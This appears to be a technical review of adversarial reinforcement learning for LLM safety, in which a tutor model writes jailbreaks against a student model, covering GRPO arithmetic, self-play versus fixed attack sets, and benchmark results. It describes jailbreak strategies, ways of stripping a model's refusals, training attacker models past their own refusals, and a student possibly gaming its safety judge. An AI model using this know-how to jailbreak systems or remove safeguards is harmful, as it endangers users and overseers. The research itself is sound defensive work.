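# Tutor-guided on-policy reinforcement learning for safety against adaptive attackers

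## What the method is and how one training step runs

Tutor-guided on-policy reinforcement learning is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. During training, one model (the tutor) keeps writing new attacks, and the model being trained for safety (the student) answers them. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most papers call the tutor the attacker or red-team model, and the student the defender or target. Most published experiments use open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

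Safety training has two conflicting aims, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The model should deflect harmful requests by offering safe information close to the subject, and it should comply with harmless requests by helping directly. A model that refuses everything meets the first aim but fails the second.

A jailbreak is an input built to draw a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. Some jailbreaks use a single message, while others spread the intent over a conversation so that no one message looks alarming. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conversational ones into role play, splitting a harmful question into milder parts, reversing the stated purpose, and mixtures of these.

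*STAR* (2024) uses the term "red teaming" for any method of probing a system adversarially to learn how it fails. Red teaming can produce a fixed attack set, a collection of attacks that stays the same once training starts. For example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, came with a public set of 38,961 attacks. Training a model on such a set makes it better at resisting the attacks in it.

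An adaptive attacker reads the refusal, changes the approach and tries again. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) refers to the attacker's advantage of planning around a defence that is already in place. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) argues that safety alignment is not a static classification problem, because attacks change in response to the defence. A live tutor brings some of this adaptation into training.

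### One step, from seed to update

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure line by line, so it is a good example. The step starts from a seed prompt, a plain request from a pool of 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless ones. The tutor rewrites the seed into a single harder prompt, either hiding the intent of a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious.

The tutor also rewrites harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as essential, because a student that saw only harmful rewrites could score well by refusing every one. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also mix harmless requests into each batch, but their training objective has the student answer these in their original form.

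The student receives only the rewritten prompt, not the seed or the reasoning the tutor wrote before settling on the attack. It samples several answers to that prompt, called rollouts. The judge (for Wen and colleagues, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard) marks each rollout for harmful content and for refusal. A reward rule converts these marks into a numerical reward, taking into account whether the seed was harmful. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group of rollouts and updates the student's weights, but not the tutor's.

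After a set number of these steps, the two models swap roles, so the student is frozen and the tutor learns. For each seed, the tutor writes a group of rewrites and the student answers each one once. The tutor's reward is the negative of the student's, plus a small term for correct formatting. The group now holds several attacks built on one seed, rather than several answers to one attack as it did when the student was learning. Each attack's score depends on a single sampled answer, so it is a rather noisy measure of how good the attack was.

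Other teams keep the same outline but vary the details. Paulus and colleagues draw two rewrites per seed and two answers per rewrite, and their judge picks the better of each pair instead of giving a score. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the exchange run for several turns, with the tutor reading each reply before writing its next message. Every turn is a separate training example with its own score, and the conversation stops early once an attack scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents, the seed also describes the scenario and the environment, and one rollout is the student's full sequence of actions on a task.

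### On-policy learning

The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a person or a stronger model writes a good reply to each attack and the student learns to reproduce it word by word. This process doesn't use the student's own answers, so if the student makes a mistake unlike anything in the written data, the training doesn't correct it directly.

In on-policy learning, the current version of the student generates the rollouts, and the judge only grades them. The training data therefore changes as the student does. Bad rollouts stop coming from weaknesses that training has fixed and start coming from new ones that the tutor finds.

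*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), contains a fairly clean test of whether training samples should come from the current model. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One used solutions sampled from the model before this training began, and the other used solutions sampled from the current model throughout training. The two performed about equally at first, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. This is what one would expect if samples from an outdated version of the model make training less effective. The result is only suggestive for safety training, because refusals are harder to grade than mathematics answers, which are either right or wrong.

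Training described as "on-policy" is not always strictly so in practice. GRPO samples rollouts from a snapshot of the student and may update the student more than once before sampling again. Paulus and colleagues depart further from on-policy sampling in their main variant, which draws rollouts from a running average of earlier weights. They report that this made training much more stable than pure on-policy sampling.

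### The GRPO advantage

An algorithm needs some way to tell whether a reward is good for the prompt in question. A reward of 0.6 might be excellent against a difficult attack and poor against a feeble one. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The average reward of the group serves as the expectation, and each rollout gets an advantage:

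advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the student produces eight rollouts in response to one attack. Six are safe and earn a reward of 1, and two are unsafe and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75, and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives each safe rollout an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or +0.58, and each unsafe rollout −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or −1.73.

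The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. Here each unsafe answer gets three times the weight of each safe answer, in the opposite direction. The advantages sum to zero over the group (6 × 0.58 ≈ 2 × 1.73). If only one of the eight answers were unsafe, its advantage would be −2.65 and each safe answer's would be +0.38, so the update corrects each unsafe answer more strongly when such answers are rare. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that group.

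The standard deviation of 0.433 comes from dividing by the number of rollouts, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. Software that divides by one less than that number gives 0.463 instead, which changes the advantages to +0.54 and −1.62.

GRPO also limits how much the student changes. It clips the update once an answer's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and it adds a penalty when the student drifts from a reference copy of itself.

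### Four arrangements of tutor and student

When the tutor is frozen, it writes new attacks for each seed and only the student learns. Training the tutor against a frozen student produces a stronger attacker. In co-training, two separate models both learn in the same run, either in turns or together. In self-play, a single model acts as both tutor and student, so every update changes both.

A project can use more than one of these in sequence. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train tutors against a frozen GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model. They then co-train tutors of 7 and 14 billion parameters against a 7-billion-parameter student from the open Qwen2.5 family, updating the two sides alternately. Wen and colleagues freeze their tutor only until its turn to train. Paulus and colleagues update both models in every iteration. Liu and colleagues use self-play with five models of 3 to 14 billion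 parameters, and they train with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO, instead of GRPO.

Researchers disagree about self-play, in which one model acts as both attacker and student. Liu and colleagues favor it partly because training one model takes fewer resources than training two. Wen and colleagues object that the two roles' opposite goals send conflicting updates to the same weights. Paulus and colleagues share that concern and add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a student. Liu and colleagues partly concede the point about conflicting updates, since they found it critical to normalize the advantages separately for each role.

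Part of the case for letting both sides learn comes from game theory. Liu and colleagues treat training as a zero-sum game, in which the tutor loses whatever the student gains. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its play alone, the student answers every possible prompt safely. They assume that a refusal scores zero, and since the student can always refuse, its average score at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt drew a negative score, the tutor would gain by switching to that prompt, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the student responds as well as possible to each attack separately, and extend the guarantee from the average answer to every answer the student might give.

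Liu and colleagues conclude that the guarantee no longer holds if either side is frozen. This is mathematically correct but should have little influence on the choice of training arrangement. The theorem counts a response as safe if the judge rates it safe, even when the judge is wrong. Real training runs also do not reach the equilibrium on which the guarantee depends. Liu and colleagues call it hard to reach in practice, and Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for large language models.

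### Origins

The idea of setting one language model to attack another goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answer them, and a classifier flag offensive replies. Half a million questions from an untrained tutor drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but by then the tutor kept repeating one kind of attack, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The chatbot was never updated, and the paper suggested joint training of the two models for later work. The next schemes alternated attack and repair. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started both tutor and student from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and trained with about 1,700 handwritten prompts, keeping another 700 for evaluation. In each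 round they fine-tuned the tutor on the attacks that had worked, and the student on those of its own answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness. After four rounds the rate of unsafe answers on adversarial test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, with helpfulness about stable. Guo and colleagues applied the alternating scheme to conversations of up to five rounds and updated both models in each of three iterations, with students of about 7 billion parameters. These schemes adapt with a delay, because each side spends a round learning from a fixed version of its opponent. Liu and colleagues complain that tutors trained this way overfit to exploits that no longer work. The online methods of 2025 and 2026 shorten the delay to a few training steps or remove it.

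## Deciding between a fixed attack set and a live tutor

A fixed attack set takes less compute than a live tutor because it needs no second model, and two runs on the same set are easy to compare. The argument for a live tutor starts from the fact that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same score.

### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose the judge marks each answer simply as safe or unsafe, and the student answers a certain attack unsafely with probability p. Eight independent rollouts all fail with probability p^8, and all succeed with probability (1 − p)^8. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one answer of each kind, is therefore:

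1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

If the student fails a quarter of the time, 90% of groups are mixed. That share falls to 57% at a failure rate of 10%, 34% at 5%, and 8% at 1%. In a batch of 32 attacks on which the student fails 1% of the time, two or three groups would change the student on average, and the rest would be wasted. Increasing the rollouts per attack from 8 to 64 would raise the share of mixed groups to 47%, but it would require eight times as much sampling.

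The formula is symmetric, so a failure rate of 99% also gives 8%. A tutor whose attacks almost always work is therefore about as useless to the student as one whose attacks almost never do.

An estimate of the number of mixed groups based on the average failure rate will be too high if the rate varies between attacks. If 1,000 attacks each have a failure rate of 1%, about 77 groups will be mixed. If the student instead fails a quarter of the time on 40 of the attacks and never on the other 960, the average is still 1%, but only about 36 groups will be mixed. Any uneven spread lowers the number, because the chance of a mixed group is a concave function of the failure rate.

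The student stops learning from a fixed attack set once it can handle the attacks in it. A team can delay this by dropping the solved attacks and sampling the others more often. That saves compute, but the student then practises on fewer and fewer attacks.

### Evidence from instruction following

The cleanest test of whether changing the prompts restores the signal comes from outside safety. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student to follow instructions that contain several requirements. At the start of each of three passes through about 4,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter tutor compared two of the student's answers to each prompt. It added one requirement to the prompt, and matching criteria to the scoring rubric, only when it could not distinguish the two answers in quality.

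One prompt asked for a friendly workplace email that mentioned the company's rule on doctor's notes. All of the student's answers scored 100 out of 100, so the student had nothing to learn from them. The tutor then added a requirement to name the specific policy. The average score under the original criteria fell to 92.5, and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 14.9.

Averaged over five measures on three benchmarks, the untrained student scored 49.12, the student trained on fixed prompts 50.51, and the student trained with the tutor 51.96. Training with the tutor took 19.2 hours instead of 16.7, or 15% longer. The gain over fixed prompts is modest, and each score comes from a single training run. The paper's error margins come from evaluating the same trained model repeatedly, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

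When a model rewrote the prompts in advance to make them more complex, without seeing the student's answers, the average was 50.24, slightly worse than with the original prompts. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tutor has to base its choices on the student's answers. Their other experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Those experiments use a shorter average of three measures, on which fixed prompts work out at 42.02 and the full method scores 43.19. Adding requirements to every prompt gave 42.13, hardly better than fixed prompts. Adding them to a random 28% of prompts, the same share that the tutor chose, gave 42.82, and basing the choice on a larger model's answers instead of the student's gave 42.81. Both of these variants therefore kept about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining third may come from using the student's answers, or it may be noise between training runs.

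Stronger students run out of useful prompts sooner. On its first pass, the tutor classified 8.1% of the prompts as too easy for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 40.5% as too easy for a 4-billion-parameter student.

In these experiments, exact ties were rare when the judge gave graded scores instead of a pass or fail. The untrained student's eight responses received identical scores on only 2.34% of the original prompts. But on about a quarter of the prompts, the standard deviation was below 3 points out of 100. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a group with scores of 99 and 100 produces advantages as large as a group with scores of 0 and 100. Graded scores therefore still provide a training signal on easy prompts, but much of that signal may be inconsistency in the judge's scoring.

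It is uncertain how far this carries over to safety. Kim and colleagues did not test it there, and they warn that adding requirements may help less. A safety tutor's task is also harder, because it must find a weakness in the student, not just add requirements.

### Self-play against static attacks

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in safety training. They used five students: Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a copy of that Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. The seed prompts were 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. In self-play, the model acted as tutor to rewrite half of the seeds, then as student to answer the rewrites and the other half unchanged. The control used the same reinforcement learning on a static set of prompts, with no tutor.

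The largest difference appeared on the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain requests and jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on static attacks reduced this rate to 51.4%, and self-play to 27.2%.

Both of these students became much worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, their win rates fell from 36.9% to 22.5% with static attacks and 21.0% with self-play. Liu and colleagues repaired this by mixing in supervised examples of ordinary helpful answers during training. The win rates returned to 35.5% and 38.1%, but the gap on WildJailbreak narrowed to 50.5% for static attacks against 37.2% for self-play. This second pair is the better guide for anyone who intends to use the model. (A self-play variant that skipped the private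 reasoning before each answer kept its conversational ability without the extra data and reached 30.8%, but the experiment had no static version of it to compare with.)

The results on DAN are less favourable to self-play. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona with no rules. On the 14-billion-parameter student, self-play was well ahead without the supervised data, with an attack success rate of 4.0% against 12.2%, but the two methods tied when the data was included. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for all five students trained with the supervised data.

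| Student | WildJailbreak, static | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, static | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1, refusals removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Self-play did better than the static method on WildJailbreak with every student, by between 4.5 and 19 points. On DAN it did better only with the Llama model without refusals. The static method led by less than a point on the other four, which means little because the paper's two figures for self-play on Llama, 23.9% in one comparison and 21.3% in another, differ by more than that. On the WildGuardTest jailbreaks, self-play had the lower attack success rate for all five students. On the HarmBench jailbreaks it did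 so for three, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the ordinary Llama model did very slightly worse.

Some of the improvement may come from students refusing more readily. With the supervised data, all five self-play students complied less often than their static counterparts with harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The difference was small for the 14-billion-parameter model (96.9% against 98.8%) and larger for the Llama model without refusals (80.6% against 89.4%).

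The training curves fit the argument about lost signal. The students trained on static attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe on their training prompts but remained vulnerable to other attacks. The mixed-group formula does not apply directly, because instead of GRPO, Liu and colleagues used an algorithm that samples one answer per prompt and compares rewards across the whole batch. The signal therefore disappears only when nearly every answer in the batch scores the same.

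### How fair the comparison is

The seeds and the main benchmark both come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains plain requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced the dataset and created its harmful jailbreaks by applying tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots to plain harmful requests. Liu and colleagues took their seeds from the plain requests and used the jailbreaks as a test. In self-play the tutor also turns plain WildJailbreak requests into jailbreaks, so the student trains on prompts made in much the same way as those in the benchmark. This may be why self-play has a clear lead on WildJailbreak and almost none on DAN, whose jailbreaks have a different origin. It is probably not the whole explanation, because self-play without the supervised data also beat static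 training on DAN for all three Qwen models.

A more serious doubt is whether the control trained on any jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues describe its data as static attacks, but their appendix suggests that it trained only on the plain seed requests. If so, the experiment would show that training on jailbreaks helps against jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks have to be live.

Before training, the 14-billion-parameter student failed on 2.2% of the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest and 5.6% of those in HarmBench. With eight GRPO rollouts, the mixed-group formula gives at most about 16% and 37% mixed groups at these rates. After training on static prompts, the same student still failed on 51.4% of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, and at that rate up to 99% of groups could be mixed. The student could probably still have learned a great deal from a fixed set of ready-made jailbreaks. WildJailbreak's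 adversarial part was already such a set. Training on it would have made it unfair as a test, but DAN and HarmBench would still have been available.

Self-play also produced 50% more training samples than the control and, without the supervised data, took 44–48% longer. On four H200 graphics processors, the Llama run took 2 hours 43 minutes instead of 1 hour 51. The extra samples may be the tutor's turns, since rewriting half of the seeds adds one tutor turn for every two student answers. If so, the student answered no more prompts than the control did, but the shared weights still received 50% more training examples.

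Extra time alone is a poor explanation for self-play's gains. Both Llama runs took about three and a half hours once the supervised data was included, and self-play was still ahead on WildJailbreak. The control had nearly stopped failing on its own prompts, so training it longer on them would probably have helped little, though more varied attacks might have helped a lot.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. A team would save every attack the tutor writes during a live run, then train a fresh copy of the student on the saved attacks. Both students would face the same attacks the same number of times, but the tutor would have written them in response to only the first student's weaknesses. Any difference between the students would measure the value of adaptation. No published safety study seems to do this, or to equalize data or compute between a fixed set and a live tutor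 in some other way.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the experiment in which Kim and colleagues based the added requirements on a larger model's answers. Most of the benefit remained, which suggests that a fixed set of recorded attacks would also keep a good part of it. However, the experiment was on instruction following, which is a different problem from safety, and the difference was less than half a point.

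Another gap matters more for choosing between the two methods, because adaptive attackers are the main reason to use a live tutor. Liu and colleagues tested their self-play students against attack methods that adapt to the model's replies, but they did not run these tests on the students trained with static attacks. They compared the results only with the untrained models.

### When a fixed set is enough

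The first condition is that the student still fails on the set often enough to learn from it. A team can check this before and during training by sampling eight answers to each attack and counting the mixed groups. The set should contain jailbreaks, not only plain harmful requests, because a model with ordinary safety training already refuses most plain requests. The attacks should also come from several sources, and the team should test on attacks from a source left out of training.

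A fixed set also makes sense when the expected attackers mostly copy jailbreaks already in circulation. On DAN, with the supervised data included, static training did as well as self-play for four of the five students. The case for a fixed set is much weaker for a public system whose users can keep trying new approaches, although there is less direct evidence for a live tutor in that setting than its supporters imply.

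The choice can also wait until training has started. A team can begin with a fixed set of jailbreaks and add a tutor when the share of mixed groups falls. If the fixed set still produces plenty of mixed groups when training ends, the team has little reason to add one. Switching to a tutor works only if the tutor keeps its attacks varied, because a tutor that repeats itself is in effect a small fixed set that takes more compute to run. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tends to narrow the range of attacks during co-training. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combines the two approaches by storing earlier attacks and replaying them alongside new ones, favoring those that were difficult or that the student has rarely seen.

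## Choosing and preparing the tutor

A live tutor helps only while some of its attacks succeed, so a team needs one that can keep writing successful attacks as the student improves. The four main options are the student itself, a separate model of equal size, a larger model, and a search procedure that directs whichever model writes the attacks.

Self-play requires the fewest resources. Separate tutors do better in the published comparisons, though these come from teams that propose using one. Wen and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a self-play student of the same size released by Liu and colleagues. The judge was GPT-4o, which neither team had used in training. PAIR, an attack method that revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded 31.9% of the time against the self-play student and 25.3% against Wen and colleagues' student. The two students also differ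 in training data, algorithm and training judge, so the gap can't be attributed to the separate tutor alone.

A separate tutor the same size as the student roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Wen and colleagues gave each model four graphics processors. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced memory use by training small add-on matrices instead of the original weights, which let them run everything on four A100 processors. Using a separate tutor lets each model specialize, and the student never learns to write attacks.

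A larger tutor uses more compute per attack, roughly in proportion to its size, but only during training. Search uses the most compute because it may try hundreds of rewrites of one request. The argument for search is that it finds strategies the tutor would not have tried unprompted.

### Does a larger tutor make a safer student?

Bullwinkel and colleagues used their method, AdvGRPO, to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with tutors of two sizes. Before training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the student 85.9% of the time. Training with a 7-billion-parameter tutor reduced this to 31.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter tutor reduced it to 21.2%. The larger tutor also did better on HarmBench (4.7% against 8.1%), but the two were close on DAN (24.0% against 25.7%). The student trained with the larger tutor refused somewhat more harmless requests.

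Each of these results comes from one training run. When the team repeated its full recipe with three random seeds, the WildJailbreak figure had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If runs with either tutor vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. The gap of 10.5 points is only 1.4 times that, so it is weak evidence that larger tutors work better.

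Other parts of the training can matter more than the tutor's size. Paulus and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter tutor with the same base student and reached 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN, better than AdvGRPO's results with either tutor.

A trained tutor's size also makes a fairly small difference to how well it attacks. With a single message, AdvGRPO's 7-billion-parameter tutor succeeded against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests 69.5% of the time, and its 14-billion-parameter tutor 79.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two attackers from SEMA, an earlier method that trains a model to write all the messages of a conversation in advance. The 3-billion-parameter attacker succeeded 80.5% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter one 84.5%.

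Guo and colleagues replaced their tutor's base model, Zephyr-7B, with the newer Qwen2.5-7B and trained it for one round. The new tutor's attacks were more varied, but the answers they drew were almost equally harmful. They argue this is because writing jailbreaks takes instruction following and some creativity, not great ability. They measured only the tutors, so the more varied attacks might still have produced a better student.

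### Why an uncensored model is not a ready-made tutor

One shortcut is to use a model whose refusals someone has already removed as the tutor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried models made in three ways: abliteration, which deletes the direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing; GRP-Obliteration, which uses GRPO to train refusals away with a single harmful prompt; and supervised fine-tuning on unsafe answers.

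None of these models attacked well. Using a single message per request, an abliterated Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14.0% of HarmBench requests. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench against GPT-4.1, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the only model the team tested in both modified and unmodified versions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Single message | Conversation |
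|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.0 | 60.0 |
| Refusals removed by GRP-Obliteration | 25.5 | 55.0 |
| Trained as a tutor with AdvGRPO | 79.5 | 91.0 |

Removing the refusals made this model slightly worse as an attacker, because answering a harmful request is a different task from writing one that another model will answer. A model without refusals will do the first, but it hasn't learned where the other model's defenses are weak. AdvGRPO's tutors also confused the two tasks during training on conversations, often answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing an attack. The team detected these outputs by their layout, such as headings and numbered lists, and gave them a prompt-quality score of zero.

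General ability is not enough either. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe succeeded on only 11.5% of requests in conversation. Instructing it to follow Crescendo, a known strategy that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, raised its success rate to 35.5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient. However, it doesn't seem to require a separate step, because their own successful tutors started as ordinary models with safety training, and reinforcement learning overcame the refusals during training.

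### Preparing the tutor before co-training

A model with ordinary safety training often refuses to act as a tutor because a request to write a jailbreak resembles the requests it was trained to refuse. Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests. The problem is worse in models that reason in writing before they answer. Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning model in the AdvGRPO experiments, began with a success rate of 0.5% on HarmBench, and it often identified the task as adversarial in its reasoning and then refused. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that was short, faithful to the request and committed to the task. The refusals subsided after about ten training steps, and the model's final success rate was 71.0%.

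AdvGRPO prepares its tutor with reinforcement learning against a frozen GPT-4.1. The team found that this produced stronger and more transferable attacks than training against a weaker target. Co-training then starts from a tutor that already attacks well with single messages. To test the value of this preparation, the team ran co-training for 300 steps with and without it, using three random seeds each. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the preparation and 32.1% without it. On DAN, it was 22.9% with the preparation and 29.4% without it. Compliance with harmless requests hardly changed.

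Bullwinkel and colleagues explain this by noting that deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a new one. When both models start untrained, the student therefore gets ahead of the tutor early in training. Nearly all attacks then fail, and the student's safety scores stop varying. A prepared tutor's attacks succeed often enough from the first step to keep the scores varied.

This fits the arithmetic of mixed groups, except that the shortage of signal probably begins a little after training starts, once the student has learned to refuse simple attacks and the tutor has found no better ones. Even untrained, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23.3% of requests from AdvBench, the dataset that supplied the harmful training requests. If the student failed at that rate, 88% of groups of eight would contain both safe and unsafe answers.

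The size of the benefit is very uncertain. Without preparation, the standard deviation across seeds on WildJailbreak was 16.9 points. The 10.3-point difference between the two averages is about equal to its standard error. All four safety benchmarks moved in the same direction, but the results come from the same few students, so they don't confirm the benefit independently.

Wen and colleagues prepare their tutor with supervised examples instead. They start from SorryBench, a benchmark of 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 rewrites that use 20 techniques, including role play, appeals to authority, encoding and translation. SorryBench doesn't include the reasoning that leads from a request to its rewrite, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that reasoning. The team also took 20,000 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and had Qwen2.5-Max rewrite them to look suspicious. The tutor learns to reproduce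 these examples and then enters co-training, with turns of 15 steps each.

The resulting students did well on standard tests. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, attack success fell from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak, from 36.5% to 2.3% on the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest, and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it fell from 58.3% to 7.6% on WildJailbreak.

However, Qwen3Guard, which judged these results, also supplied the training reward. On the 320 plain requests in HarmBench, the trained 7-billion-parameter student's failure rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Both judges had put the untrained model's rate at about 25%. Wen and colleagues attribute the divergence to GPT-4o's finer scoring scale. The student may also have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe. With GPT-4o judging,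 AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies as it runs, still succeeded against the trained student 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

The tutor improved with training. With one rewrite per request, it succeeded against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker, and it also outperformed the untrained attacker on Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. Against the student it had trained with, it did slightly worse than the untrained attacker (9.0% versus 10.5%), so by the end of training that student had little left to learn from it.

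The team's comparison of tutors complicates the case for preparation. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter student, in per cent. The middle column is the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the student answered, and the last is its win rate in ordinary conversation on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
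|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| Plain harmful requests, no tutor | 12.7 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| Prepared tutor, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Unprepared tutor | 8.0 | 87.6 | 28.2 |
| Prepared tutor, co-trained | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

The student with the unprepared tutor had the lowest attack success, contrary to what AdvGRPO would suggest. The prepared tutor's advantage was that its student stayed helpful, so attack success alone is a bad way to choose a tutor. The student trained with no tutor also had lower attack success than the full method, but it refused half of the harmless requests.

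The two teams' reward rules may explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues reward the student for refusing whenever the seed was harmful, regardless of how the tutor rewrote it. If an unprepared tutor refuses its task or waters the request down, the student is rewarded for refusing a harmless message, which would teach it to refuse too much. In AdvGRPO, the student loses reward only when its answer serves the harmful request, so a failed attack gives it no incentive to refuse. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a team that rewards refusals based on the seed has more need of a prepared tutor, or should at least discard rewrites that have lost the harmful intent.

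### Adding a search procedure

A tutor that learns only from its own attempts may settle on the first approach that works. *Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a tree search to choose the approach, in a method first called ACE-Safety and later MACE. The tree starts from a plain harmful request, and each branch rewrites the previous version using a strategy from one of eight categories, so a path through the tree combines several strategies.

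At each point the search picks the strategy with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (visits to this strategy + 1)

Q is the average reward the strategy has earned at that point in the tree, and c sets how much the search explores. P is a prior estimate of how promising the strategy is. It combines the tutor's confidence in its rewrite with the probability that the student won't open its reply with a refusal.

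Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, c is 1, and two strategies both have a P of 0.2. The first has an average reward of 0.6 after eight tries, and the second has an average of 0.3 after one try. Their values are 0.67 and 0.60, so the search picks the first again. If the first gets seven more tries and its average stays the same, the values become 0.65 and 0.70, and the search picks the second.

Once the search has picked a strategy, the tutor uses it to rewrite the request six times, and the student answers each version. GPT-4 scores the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 10. The highest score becomes the reward and updates the averages along the path back to the start of the tree. Using six answers makes the search less likely to abandon a good strategy after one unlucky reply, but taking the highest score also favors strategies that work only occasionally. The search examines up to 50 points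 in the tree for each request, and both models then train on the successful attacks. The whole cycle runs four times.

Training also uses statistics from the search. Each successful attack gets a weight equal to the average Q along its path, divided by 0.96 raised to the power of its depth. With equal averages, an attack found at depth eight gets a third more weight than one found at depth one, because it was harder to reach. ACE-Safety's published formula uses these weights to normalize the advantages a second time, across the whole tree. Taken literally, this step does almost nothing, because GRPO has already normalized each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any weighted combination of such groups has the same mean and standard deviation. The step has an effect only when there are groups whose scores all tie.

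The ablations in the MACE version also suggest that the statistics matter less than the attacks themselves. Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the increase in attack success against the student:

| Change | Increase in attack success |
|---|---|
| Random rewriting instead of tree search | 20.7% |
| Tutor frozen | 12.8% |
| Attacks that show the tutor's progress between rounds left out | 6.0% |
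| Attacks that survived a student update left out | 5.0% |
| Search statistics left out of learning | 3.7% |
| Same prior for every strategy | 2.9% |

They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Starting from the full method's average of 8.8%, random rewriting would give 29.5% if they are percentage points and 10.6% if they are relative changes. The components rank in the same order either way. Freezing the tutor made results worse here, but a frozen tutor gave lower attack success in the MAGIC table, so it remains unsettled whether letting the tutor keep learning helps.

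The average attack success rate of 8.8% covers four students with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three established attack methods. It was 65.1% without a defense and 19.0% with MART, the alternating scheme of Ge and colleagues. The method's own final tutor succeeded 17.5% of the time on requests held out of training, about twice as often as the established attacks, so a team should also test against its own tutor.

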